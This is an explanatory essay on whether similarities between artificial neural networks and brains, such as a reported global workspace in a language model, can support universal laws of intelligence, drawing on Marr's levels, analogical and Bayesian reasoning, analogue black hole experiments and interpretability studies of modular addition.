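# Can Resemblances Between Neural Networks and Brains Support Universal Laws of Intelligence?

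## What is compared, and what a universal law would say

Artificial neural networks are computer programs loosely modeled on nervous tissue. They consist of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, and they learn a task from examples. Researchers often find structures in trained networks that resemble something in the brain, and some conclude that brains and machines have arrived at a general principle of intelligence. This idea is usually called universality, the thesis that sufficiently capable systems develop the same representations or mechanisms despite different origins.

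A recent example concerns the global workspace, which one theory of consciousness describes as a limited store whose contents reach many specialised processes at once. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that something similar had formed in its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training, and it invited two originators of the theory to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) wrote that the workspace "may provide a universal computational solution to the problem of flexible processing". They proposed that biological and artificial systems converge on it when they must chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on their own processing.

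For that to hold, the workspace in the brain and the structure in the model would have to be the same thing in some sense that one can spell out. The demands that Dehaene and Naccache name would have to be what caused the structure to appear, rather than some accident of the model's design or of the human writing it learned from. Other systems under the same demands would have to develop it too. If a quite different arrangement could meet those demands equally well, the law would not be universal.

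### What researchers can observe and alter

An artificial network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers x₁, x₂, … from other units and outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where f is a simple function, b is a constant, and each weight w is the strength of a connection. A unit's activation is its output for a given input. Training sets the weights: a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. For a language model, the error is how poorly it predicts the next word or piece of a word. Nobody decides in advance what a unit in a middle layer should respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards. They look for representations, which are patterns of activity that encode some feature of the network's input or task, such as the language of a passage.

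*Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) gives round figures of one hundred billion neurons and one hundred trillion connections, or synapses, for the human brain. Neurons signal mainly by spikes, which are voltage pulses lasting about a millisecond. Fine electrodes record spikes from cells near their tips, and fluorescent dyes or proteins make the activity of many cells visible under a microscope. Functional MRI, the most common method in healthy people, tracks changes in blood oxygen, so each point in the image pools the activity of a great many cells over several seconds. Doctors can also learn from lesions, by seeing which abilities a patient loses when a stroke or an operation damages a region. Ganguli mentions patients with chronic pain in whom damage to the cingulate cortex separates the felt pain from the suffering that normally goes with it. The counterpart in an artificial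 network is ablation, in which a researcher silences some units and sees what stops working.

An artificial network is far easier to study than a brain. The first advantage that interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) is that one can get every unit's response to as many stimuli as desired. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds access to every weight and to noise-free activity, whereas cortical neurons are noisy. Sejnowski notes in *Are brains and AI converging?*, a 2024 book excerpt, that training a monkey takes weeks to months for each task. Since a neuron may take part in many tasks, an interpretation based on only one task can mislead. Near-complete optical recordings exist for flies and zebrafish larvae, with around 100,000 neurons.

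The gap is even wider for experiments that alter the system. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) compares what experimenters can do to memory in different systems. In rodents, they can label the cells that were active during learning and later switch those cells on or off. The drugs and electrical stimulation used in macaques and people usually affect much broader circuits. In a language model, experimenters can overwrite an activation or edit a weight, then run the identical case again. In the table below, "yes" means somebody has shown the capability in at least one setting, though not necessarily reliably or without side effects.

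| Experiment on memory | Humans and macaques | Rodents | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturb a memory system broadly and change behaviour or output | yes | yes | yes |
| Manipulate one identified memory-related state | no | yes | yes |
| Make a lasting, targeted change to one association | no | partly | yes |
| Delete one memory and leave related knowledge unchanged | no | no | no |
| Trace the whole causal path from a representation to complex behaviour | no | no | no |

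The access described in the last two rows does not guarantee understanding. Salehjahromi and colleagues caution that a strong effect from altering one component may reveal a step in a distributed process rather than the place where a fact is stored. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites work suggesting that artificial networks hold information in a denser and more tangled form than brains do, which may offset some of the advantage of easier access.

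Because of this imbalance, a comparison can be only as detailed as the less detailed of the two sets of evidence. Researchers may know which directions of activity carry a concept in a language model and what happens when they replace that concept with another. Dehaene and Naccache call an experiment of that kind "a dream for neuroscientists". But if the evidence from people consists of scans and spoken reports, researchers can show only that the two systems share a role or a broad profile of activity, and anything finer is conjecture for now.

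### Levels of description, and what "the same" means

Whether two systems do something in the same way depends on how closely one looks. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the vision neuroscientist Marr (1982), who held that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires describing it at three levels. One of his examples is a supermarket cash register.

The computational level describes what the machine computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers require of a bill. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress this "why", which many readers of Marr overlook. Answering it requires looking outside the machine, at its environment and task. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and the steps it carries out on them, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying one when the sum reaches ten.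 The implementation level describes the physical parts, which may be cogs or transistors.

Marr observes that a child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying as she goes, may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, although a brain and a pencil have little in common with the register's wiring. A measuring jug also adds, but without digits or carrying. If someone pours in 200 millilitres of water and then 300 more, the scale reads 500.

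The register and the jug have a *functional analogy*, which means that they have parts that play the same role, whatever those parts are made of and however they work. The child and the register have more in common, because they also have *mechanistic identity* at the level of the algorithm. Two systems are mechanistically identical, at a stated level of detail, when they do something by the same operations organised in the same way. The level must be stated because any two physical things differ if one looks closely enough.

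Addition is also a real point of comparison between brains and machines. Ganguli notes that a digital computer adds using circuits of many transistors, whereas a neuron sums its incoming voltages directly, because voltages superpose by the laws of electromagnetism. An artificial unit and a neuron match if both are described as forming a weighted sum, but in how it physically adds, the neuron is closer to the jug than to the computer.

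Systems that behave identically can still differ at the level below. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to report whether the number of ones in a sequence so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carried the answer in each network, by replacing those units' activity with activity from a different input and checking whether the output changed to match that input. Two units were enough in ten networks, nineteen networks needed three, and one needed four. Marr had given a related warning, urging extreme caution in inferring algorithms from recordings of biological neurons, particularly before one has a clear idea of what the system needs to compute.

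Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to have dedicated cells with long-distance connections, and they note that the structure in Claude is spread over ordinary units. They count this difference as an implementation detail, largely irrelevant to whether machines can process information consciously. That leaves open whether the claim is that the two share only a function or also an algorithm. If "global workspace" means only "whatever makes information available for flexible reasoning and report", then every system that reasons flexibly and reports has one by definition, and the law has no content. The claim gains content as one adds details of how the workspace operates, e.g. that its capacity is small and that items compete for entry, but each detail is also another way for the claim to be false.

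### How far a claim reaches

Claims of this sort differ in scope, i.e. in the range of systems they cover. The workspace can illustrate four scopes, from the narrowest to the widest:

- One system: Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains a small set of representations that it can report and use in many different computations.
- One family of systems: large language models trained on human text develop such a set.
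- Every system that solves a given task under given constraints: whatever must chain reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on its own processing, with limited resources, develops such a set.
- Every intelligent system: nothing can be intelligent without a global workspace.

Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the next. A thorough analysis of Claude may settle the first claim but leave the second open, since another company's model might work differently. The third covers systems nobody has built and animals nobody has examined, so it needs either a wide sample or an argument from the task itself. The sentence from Dehaene and Naccache, with its list of demands, makes the third claim, hedged by "may". It is easily read as the fourth, because many people would more or less equate flexible processing with intelligence. The fourth claim would cover an octopus that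 solves problems but reports nothing in words, which the third, as worded, excludes.

### Laws, frequent patterns and useful designs

Even a claim with a clear scope may fall short of a law. A law here means a regularity without exceptions, or a quantitative relation, that holds under conditions that can be stated. The "scaling laws" of machine learning are candidates for the quantitative kind. They relate a network's performance to its size, the amount of data and the computation used in training, typically as error ∝ N⁻ᵃ, where N is one of these resources and a is a measured constant. Ganguli expects much more efficient scaling to be possible. If so, the present curves describe particular ways of choosing data and training networks, and learning in general need not follow them.

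A pattern can be common without being a universal law. Ganguli points out that vertebrates have kept the same large divisions of the brain (cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum) for some five hundred million years. But these animals inherited the plan from common ancestors, so their number alone is little evidence that an intelligent system needs it. Usefulness doesn't establish a law either. Sejnowski recounts how the hierarchy of areas in the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, which became very good at recognising images. Their success shows that the arrangement works, but not that it is the only one that would, and engineers built in the resemblance to the brain from the start.

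A pattern could count as a law if it were shown that the task and its constraints leave no alternative. Marr's cash register is a small example of this kind of argument. He lists what a fair bill requires: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, splitting them into piles does not change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions do not quite define addition, although Marr says they do. A shop that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy all four, yet it would charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. For prices in whole cents, it is enough to add the condition that several identical items cost that many times the price of one. The slip is small, but it shows why each step of a derivation from constraints needs checking.

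A sound derivation at this level would still determine only *what* the register computes. The child, the register and the jug all satisfy it. To determine the algorithm, the constraints have to affect how the computation is done, for instance by limiting time, energy or wiring. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that task, behaviour and network architecture, together with a few biological details, heavily constrain the algorithm. It identifies energy efficiency and nonnegativity (a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes) as particularly important details. It also guesses, with evident reluctance, that ion channels, dendrites, oscillations and spiking itself matter less in most of the cases known so far. If this is right, a law could cover both brains and machines despite their different materials, provided that the machines face the few constraints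 that matter. Tomaso Poggio, who developed the idea of levels with Marr, has since proposed laws of intelligence derived from constraints.

### The search for a unified science

Research into principles shared by brains and artificial networks predates the current interest in language models. Ganguli, a Stanford physicist who also works in neurobiology, proposes one version of this research in his 2026 *Daedalus* essay. He calls for a unified science of intelligence that would explain how it emerges in both artificial and biological networks. His programme would use the physics of complex systems to explain how large networks learn, use neuroscience to find out why brains are so much more efficient, run neural algorithms on quantum hardware, and build "digital twins" of brains, which are models that predict neural activity well enough for experimenters to try out interventions on them first.

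Ganguli's clearest example of something universal comes from physics. A network's error can be pictured as the height of a landscape, with one horizontal direction for every weight, so that training is a walk downhill. A point is the bottom of a valley only if the ground rises in every direction. With two directions this is common enough that a walker can easily get stuck in a high valley. As a crude model, suppose that at a flat point each of n directions is equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The chance that all of them rise is then 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in four for two directions, about one in a million for twenty, and effectively zero for a billion. The directions in a real network are not independent, but the model illustrates the result that Ganguli reports. In high dimensions bad valleys are exponentially rare, most flat points are saddles with some way down, and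 the true valleys lie close to the lowest level. He suggests that this may help to explain why networks can achieve low training error at all.

This regularity has a stated condition (many dimensions) and an explanation, which makes it a much stronger candidate for a law than most claimed resemblances between networks and brains. But it describes landscapes and is not specific to intelligence. Physicists developed the mathematics for cooling materials with enormous numbers of particles, which are not intelligent. The regularity also does not predict which representations a network will form during training, and most claims of convergence are about representations.

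Ganguli also stresses the differences. Language models train on the order of ten trillion words, about 100,000 times the one hundred million or so that a person meets. A brain runs on 20 watts, while training a large model can draw tens of megawatts. Image classifiers still fail on alterations too small for a person to see, and he concludes that AI perceives and thinks in a fundamentally different and less robust way than people do. These differences do not contradict his programme, because a single theory can cover two systems by explaining why they differ, as one theory of heat covers both ice and steam. But the case for a unified science does not show that brains and networks work alike.

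## How a resemblance can count as evidence

People who argue by analogy start from resemblances between two systems and conclude that a feature known in only one of them is probably present in the other too. Philosophers call the better-known system the source and the other the target. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets may support life, because they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and obey gravity as the earth does. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would also dull pain, and tests on animals and then on people proved him right. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that describes both cases, says that nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for valid inferences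 of this kind.

### Which similarities matter

The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied some useful terms in 1921. The *positive analogy* consists of the known similarities between two systems, and the *negative analogy* of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of one system (the source) that may or may not have a counterpart in the other (the target). The philosopher Mary Hesse (1966) arranged such comparisons in a table with one column for each system. The table below compares an image-recognition network with the human visual system. Its last row describes an invented experiment in which researchers silence parts of the network and find that it recognises animals mainly by the texture of their coats.

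| | Network (source) | Human visual system (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Sorts photographs into categories | Sorts photographs into categories |
| Positive analogy | Activity in its layers correlates with brain scans | Produces those scans |
| Negative analogy | Takes a panda for a gibbon after tiny changes to the pixels | Still sees a panda |
| Neutral analogy | Relies on coat texture (invented) | Unknown |

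Counting similarities is a poor way to judge the strength of an analogy, because there is no fixed way to count them. "Processes images in stages" could be one similarity or ten, depending on whether one lists the stages separately, and an advocate of the analogy will naturally list more than a critic. This is a problem for John Stuart Mill's view that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they agree in the next one. Many similarities are also irrelevant. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments; for instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so.

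Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the shared features and the inferred one in the source. She also ruled out analogies where the source and target differ in an essential way. For example, physicists had modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid. On her view, this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Paul Bartha (2010) proposed more general requirements, which also cover mathematics and cases where the cause is unknown. He asks for a *prior association*, meaning a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, and for a reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

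In one of Bartha's examples, the fact that a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter might suggest that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, so Bartha advises looking at the proof. One proof for rectangles uses the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The same is true of three positive numbers. If a box has edges a, b and c, then fixing the surface area fixes the sum ab + bc + ca, and the product of these three terms is (abc)², the square of the volume. The volume is therefore largest when the three terms are equal, which makes the box a cube. The analogy succeeds because what made the first result true also holds in the second case.

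For the network in the table, the prior association would have to link the correlation with brain scans to the reliance on texture. Researchers could test for this link by silencing the units that respond to texture. If the network's activity still correlated with the scans as well as before, texture would have nothing to do with the match, and the match would be no reason to think that people rely on texture. If the correlation collapsed, there would be a connection that could be extended to people. Researchers would still need to consider the negative analogy, which includes the fact that people still see a panda when changed pixels make the network see a gibbon. If the network makes this mistake because the pixels disturb how it processes texture, the difference counts directly against the conclusion that people rely on texture. If the mistake has some other source, the difference may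 not matter here.

Even a good analogy often establishes only that an idea is worth testing. Schaumann's analogy did this, and tests on animals and people provided the rest of the evidence. Analogies between brains and networks can legitimately serve the same purpose, although many authors go on to draw firmer conclusions from them.

### Affirming the consequent

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) object to how many researchers draw those conclusions. They reconstruct the usual argument as follows. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain recordings, it does what humans do. This model correlates with them. Therefore, it does what humans do.

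The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone really believes the first premise. If it were true, any model that plainly does not do what humans do would fail to correlate with human data. Image classifiers that mistake pandas for gibbons are a counterexample. Researchers usually respond to such errors by saying that the network needs different training or some extra mechanism, not by denying the correlation. They can defend the converse premise, that if a model does what humans do, then it will correlate with human data. But this premise and a correlation do not imply that the model does what humans do, because arguing from "if Q then P" and "P" to "Q" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

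Guest and Martin illustrate the gap with two clocks that look the same and keep the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Nobody can learn about the gears in the first by opening the second. Like the cash register and the measuring jug, the clocks do the same job by different mechanisms, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*. Someone who ignored this could argue that because clockwork clocks show the time and need winding, digital clocks, which also show the time, must need winding too.

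The objection is correct about deduction. But scientists rarely deduce their theories from data, and Guest and Martin say in a footnote that they do not advocate applying deductive rules to problems of induction. *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, gives the example of Socrates, who is in a foul mood whenever he rises early. If he is in a foul mood today, it does not follow that he rose early, since other things may upset him. Yet his mood is good evidence that he rose early if he is nearly always cheerful after a long sleep, and hardly evidence at all if he is grumpy most days.

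The natural reply to Guest and Martin is that researchers are inferring the best explanation of the match. Such inferences, which philosophers call abduction, are common in science, and Guest and Martin accept that abduction has the same logical form as the fallacy. They add that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and that the field may not have any yet. For the reply to succeed, then, the hypothesis must be definite enough to predict the match. The match must also be less expected under rival hypotheses, including dull ones such as "both systems learned from the same pictures".

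Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a 2023 article by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. They judge the evidence that deep networks recognise objects as people do to be remarkably weak, and recommend severe testing. Roughly, a test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Recognising photographs as well as people do is not a severe test of whether a network works as people do, because many systems that work differently could also pass it.

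Universality is still harder to establish. Even excellent evidence that a network and the brain use the same mechanism would not show why they do. A general law could explain it, but one system could also have got the mechanism from the other.

### What a match is worth: an invented example

Bayes' theorem makes the point about Socrates quantitative. For a claim H and an observation E,

P(H | E) = P(H) P(E | H) / [P(H) P(E | H) + P(not H) P(E | not H)].

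Here P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the claim before the observation, and P(H | E) is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards. All the numbers that follow are invented. Let H be the claim that every system that must reason flexibly and report on its own processing develops a global workspace, and give it a prior of 0.10. Let E be the discovery of a workspace in some language model, and suppose that this has a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true. (It is not quite 1, since the researchers might miss it.)

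The remaining number is the probability of finding a workspace even if the claim is false. Suppose it is 0.60. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 100 would be true and would yield 95 matches, while 900 would be false and would yield 540. Only 95 of the 635 matches would belong to true claims, so finding a workspace raises the claim's probability only from 0.10 to a posterior of about 0.15. If a false claim would produce a match with probability 0.10 instead, false claims would yield only 90 matches, and the same finding would give a posterior of about 0.51.

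| Observation | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One match, unlikely otherwise | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| One match, likely otherwise | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Five independent matches, each likely otherwise | 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774 | 0.60⁵ ≈ 0.078 | 0.53 |
| Five matches in models that are in effect copies | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| One failure to match, where a match was likely otherwise | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

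More models can help, but only if they are independent. When five models each have their own chance of matching, five matches in a row are much harder to explain away, and the posterior climbs to about 0.53. Now suppose instead that the models learned from nearly the same text and have nearly the same design, so that if one of them has a workspace then all of them do. Examining the other four adds nothing, and the posterior stays at 0.15 however many more such models one examines. Real models fall somewhere in between. The general principle is that matches accumulate only to the extent that, if the claim were false, one match would not make the next more likely. A count of models is therefore a poor measure of the evidence. (Comparative biologists have a similar problem when they count how often a trait evolved.)

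Guest and Martin complain that researchers explain failures away, and the last row of the table shows why this matters. With these numbers, a failure divides the odds on the claim by eight, whereas a success multiplies them by only about 1.6, so it would take five independent successes to make up for one failure. A researcher who reports every match as support but treats every mismatch as a reason to adjust the model is therefore discarding the more informative results.

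The prior is harder to settle, and Bayes' theorem does not supply it. A sceptic who began at 0.01 would reach less than 0.02 after one match with the 0.60 figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some Bayesians use analogies when setting the prior. On this view, a good analogy shows that a hypothesis is serious enough to deserve a prior that later observations could raise. It would then be a mistake to count the same similarities again as new evidence, because they were already used to justify the prior.

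### Why a match may be likely anyway

So the strength of the evidence from a resemblance depends a good deal on how probable the match would be if the universal claim were false. Nobody can measure that probability directly, but there are several reasons to think it is often high.

One reason a language model might resemble a human mind is that it learned from human text. People write down their reasoning, describe what they are thinking and report what they notice, and a model that learns to predict such text may reproduce some of the organisation behind it. The resemblance would then be partly inherited. This possibility is a particular problem for claims about report and reasoning, because human text is full of both. A match in a system trained without human words or human choices would be stronger evidence.

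Architectures borrowed from neuroscience raise a similar worry. Sejnowski recounts that the hierarchy of visual areas inspired convolutional networks. It would be unsurprising if such a network processed an image in stages, with later units responding to larger parts of the picture, because its designers arranged it that way. But if the network developed another brain-like property that did not follow from its wiring, that property could still be evidence. Researchers would need to train networks with different wiring to find out whether the property depends on it.

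Researchers also search for matches. If a single comparison between a network and a brain has a 0.10 chance of producing an impressive match by accident, someone who tries nine independent comparisons, e.g. with different layers, brain regions and similarity scores, has a 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61 chance of finding at least one. That alone turns the more favourable figure in the invented example into the less favourable one. Honest and careful researchers can have this problem too, if they stop searching when they find what they expected. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light atoms emit for the patterns of musical harmonics. Quantum theory eventually explained atomic spectra in a completely different way.

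Another difficulty is that some descriptions fit almost anything. Guest and Martin consider the proposal that deep networks explain the brain because both perform nonlinear transformations of their inputs. This is true of everything the brain does, so it explains neither what the brain computes nor how. A global workspace defined purely by its function has the same defect. A match under such a description is almost certain whether or not there is a law, so by Bayes' theorem it should barely change our confidence that one exists.

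Researchers can address some of these problems by saying in advance what would count as a match, reporting all the comparisons they tried, and running the same test on untrained networks or on systems that should not have the property. Shared training data is harder to deal with because the most capable language models all learn from large amounts of human writing.

### Black holes in the laboratory

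Physicists have faced a similar question about black holes, which they cannot reach. In 1975 Stephen Hawking showed that, on certain assumptions, black holes emit thermal radiation. Nobody can currently test this directly. In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying a fluid instead. If a fluid flows inward and at some point exceeds the speed of sound, sound from beyond that point cannot escape, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. Unruh called this a "dumb hole". Hawking's formula for the temperature of the radiation is T = ħκ/2π, in units where the speed of the waves and Boltzmann's constant are both 1. For a black hole, κ is the gravity at its edge, and for a dumb hole, it is the acceleration of the fluid as it passes the speed of sound. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, notes that in 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported observing a quantum version of the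 effect in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a very cold gas.

Steinhauer and the physicist Daniel Harlow disagreed about whether an experiment on a fluid can count as evidence about black holes. Steinhauer spoke of experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) reports that Harlow dismissed such experiments as amusing engineering that "won't teach us anything about black holes".

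Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that an experiment on a fluid can, under certain conditions, count as evidence that black holes emit Hawking radiation. With a suitable flow, the equations for sound in the fluid have the same mathematical form as the equations for waves near a black hole. Dardashti and colleagues do not think this is enough, because Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electric force also have the same form, although one concerns masses and the other charges. Every model leaves out some properties of its system, on the assumption that they do not affect the result. These assumptions may be quite different for the two models, and an experimenter can check them for the fluid but not for the black hole. To connect the two, they propose a *universality argument*, together with observations of the counterpart of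 Hawking radiation in several different kinds of system.

The best-understood universality arguments concern materials near a critical point. As water approaches the temperature at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities falls to zero in proportion to (C − T)^β, where T is the temperature, C is its critical value and β is about 0.33. The magnetisation of certain magnets falls to zero with the same exponent, although their atoms have little in common with water molecules. Physicists explain this by *renormalisation*. They divide the material into small blocks, replace each block with its average, and calculate how the averages affect one another. Then they rescale and repeat. Most details of the original forces shrink at each round, and only a few features, such as the number of dimensions, still matter at large scales. Materials that share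 those features have the same large-scale behaviour.

A simpler procedure of the same sort starts with a random quantity whose average is zero, adds two independent copies of it, and divides by √2 to keep the spread the same. The same steps are then repeated on the result. Each round divides the distribution's skewness, or lopsidedness, by √2. After ten rounds, which combine 1,024 of the original values, only 1/32 of the skewness is left, and the distribution is close to a bell curve whether the original values came from coin flips or dice rolls. The argument holds only if the copies are independent and the spread is finite.

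Besides collecting similar cases, arguments like this list conditions and give a reason why other differences do not matter. A measurement on a fluid can therefore be informative about a magnet if both meet the conditions.

Whether such an argument works for black holes is disputed. Hawking's calculation has a weak point, because if one traces the radiation back to the edge of the black hole, its wavelength shrinks below the scale at which physicists trust their present theories. The equations for a fluid have a similar weak point, because they treat the fluid as continuous and break down at the scale of atoms. Physicists hope that the radiation doesn't depend on what happens at these scales. *What's so special about black hole simulations?* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2025) describes a theorem of Unruh and Schützhold that it doesn't, provided three conditions hold. One is that the outgoing particles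 begin in their ground state as judged by an observer falling freely near the edge. Unruh and Schützhold remark that exceptions to the conditions "do not appear to be unphysical". Nappo and Cangiotti argue that the theorem is not evidence for Hawking's prediction without independent evidence that black holes satisfy the conditions.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, go further. They hold that anyone who argues from the fluid to black holes must assume that the framework behind Hawking's calculation describes real black holes, which is part of what is in doubt, so the argument is circular. Nappo and Cangiotti think this objection would also rule out good inferences. When Galileo inferred from shadows on the moon that it had mountains, he had to assume that light travels in straight lines there as it does on earth, which nobody had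 confirmed either. They prefer an account based on Hesse. On this account, black holes and dumb holes share physical features that experts recognise without relying on Hawking's model, such as a stable horizon and a maximum speed for the waves, and these allow the experiments to lend his prediction some limited support. That position is reasonable, but such support falls well short of significant confirmation.

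Repeating the experiment in other materials helps only up to a point. According to *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, a physicist who already trusts the universality argument should become much more confident after a success in a second kind of system, but further successes soon add little. A physicist who distrusts the argument should hardly respond to the second success, and would need successes in a wide variety of systems to become much more confident. Given plausible prior beliefs, even an enormous range of experiments would not settle the matter. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) adds that successes are informative partly because future attempts in other kinds of system may fail.

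### A counterpart for intelligence

No argument about intelligence is as well worked out. A comparable one would name a few conditions, such as a task and limits on time or energy, and show that any system that meets them develops the same mechanism, whatever its parts and however it learns. It would also need independent evidence that both brains and networks meet the conditions. Ganguli's result about high-dimensional landscapes has the right form, but it doesn't determine which mechanism a network will develop. Measurements could show that different networks form similar representations, but that similarity would still need an explanation, as the matching exponents of fluids and magnets once did.

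Brains are easier to study directly than black holes, so when a claim is about the human brain, researchers can often look for the mechanism itself instead of relying on a universality argument. But recordings from people and monkeys, however many there are, will not settle a claim about every intelligent system.

Nappo and Cangiotti point out that biologists generalise from model organisms partly because the animals have common ancestors. A language model shares no ancestors with people, but it learned from text that people wrote, which may justify some inferences from the model to those people. This dependence on human text also makes the model weaker evidence for a universal law, which would have to hold for systems that learned nothing from us.

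## Same function, different mechanism

Guest and Martin's two clocks keep the same time by different means. Neural networks can differ in the same way, even ones small enough to work through by hand. For example, two networks, Split and Merged, each take in two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and output their sum. Each has two hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. In Split, one hidden unit holds x₁ and the other holds x₂, and the output unit adds them. In Merged, one hidden unit holds x₁ + x₂ and the other is always 0, and the output unit copies the sum.

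| Input | Split's hidden units | Merged's hidden units | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 |

In Split, the patterns for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the farthest apart, at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41, while the pattern for (1, 1) is at a distance of 1 from each. In Merged, (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same pattern. Researchers often compare two systems by asking which inputs produce similar patterns in each, and by that standard Split and Merged are quite different. Yet no test of their outputs could distinguish them. Conversely, if Split's output unit subtracted x₂ instead of adding it, the hidden units would behave exactly as before, but the network would compute a different function.

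### What ties representation to function

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much of this freedom linear networks with one hidden layer have. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁ contains the weights into the hidden units and W₂ contains the weights out of them. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁. But Q can stretch and shear the hidden activity, and so change which inputs lie close together. A network may also keep information that the task doesn't need, as Split keeps the difference between x₁ and x₂. In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues found weights that solved the task of learning where items belong in a hierarchy, while the hidden activity for the items formed the shape of an elephant.

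They then looked for pressures that would remove this freedom. Neither the need to perform well on new data nor the need to be robust to noise in the inputs removes it. Split and Merged, for example, give the same output for every possible input, so one performs as well as the other on both new and noisy inputs.

Noise in the weights is different, because it acts inside the network. A hidden unit's activity multiplies any error in the weight leading out of it, and the outgoing weight multiplies any error in the weights leading in. With suitably scaled noise, the expected damage grows with

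(sum of squared hidden activities over all inputs) + (sum of squared output weights).

One can shrink this total by scaling the hidden units up or down and adjusting the output weights to compensate. For the three inputs in the table, the lowest possible total is about 5.66 for Split and about 4.90 for Merged. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to weight noise all have the same pattern of similarities among inputs, and that the training data determine this pattern. In the addition example, Merged has this pattern.

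A network's function therefore determines its representations if something penalises fragile weights. Such a penalty is plausible for brains, whose synapses fluctuate in strength, and for networks whose training discourages large weights. But Braun and colleagues call it an inductive bias rather than a general principle, so anyone who relies on it has to justify assuming it for the systems in question.

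The result also affects the common practice of comparing two systems by fitting a linear map that predicts one system's activity from the other's. When Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among equivalent solutions, the quality of the fit depended mainly on the type of solution, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. A network that has discarded little information can predict many others. Split's hidden units predict Merged's perfectly, but Merged's sum does not determine x₁ and x₂.

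Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different internal representations. The same team trained one with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the label it gave to any training image. They needed a special optimisation procedure for this, whereas ordinary training from small initial weights had produced a representation organised by digit. The experiment therefore shows that other solutions exist, but not that training tends to find them.

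### Clocks and pizzas

The best-studied evidence on what training does find comes from modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face where 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) that had learned to add modulo 113. They found that it placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. In a later paper other researchers named this the Clock algorithm. For a modulus p it has three steps:

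1. Represent each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, i.e. how often the numbers wind around the circle.
2. Multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

The networks did this at several frequencies in parallel and added up the scores.

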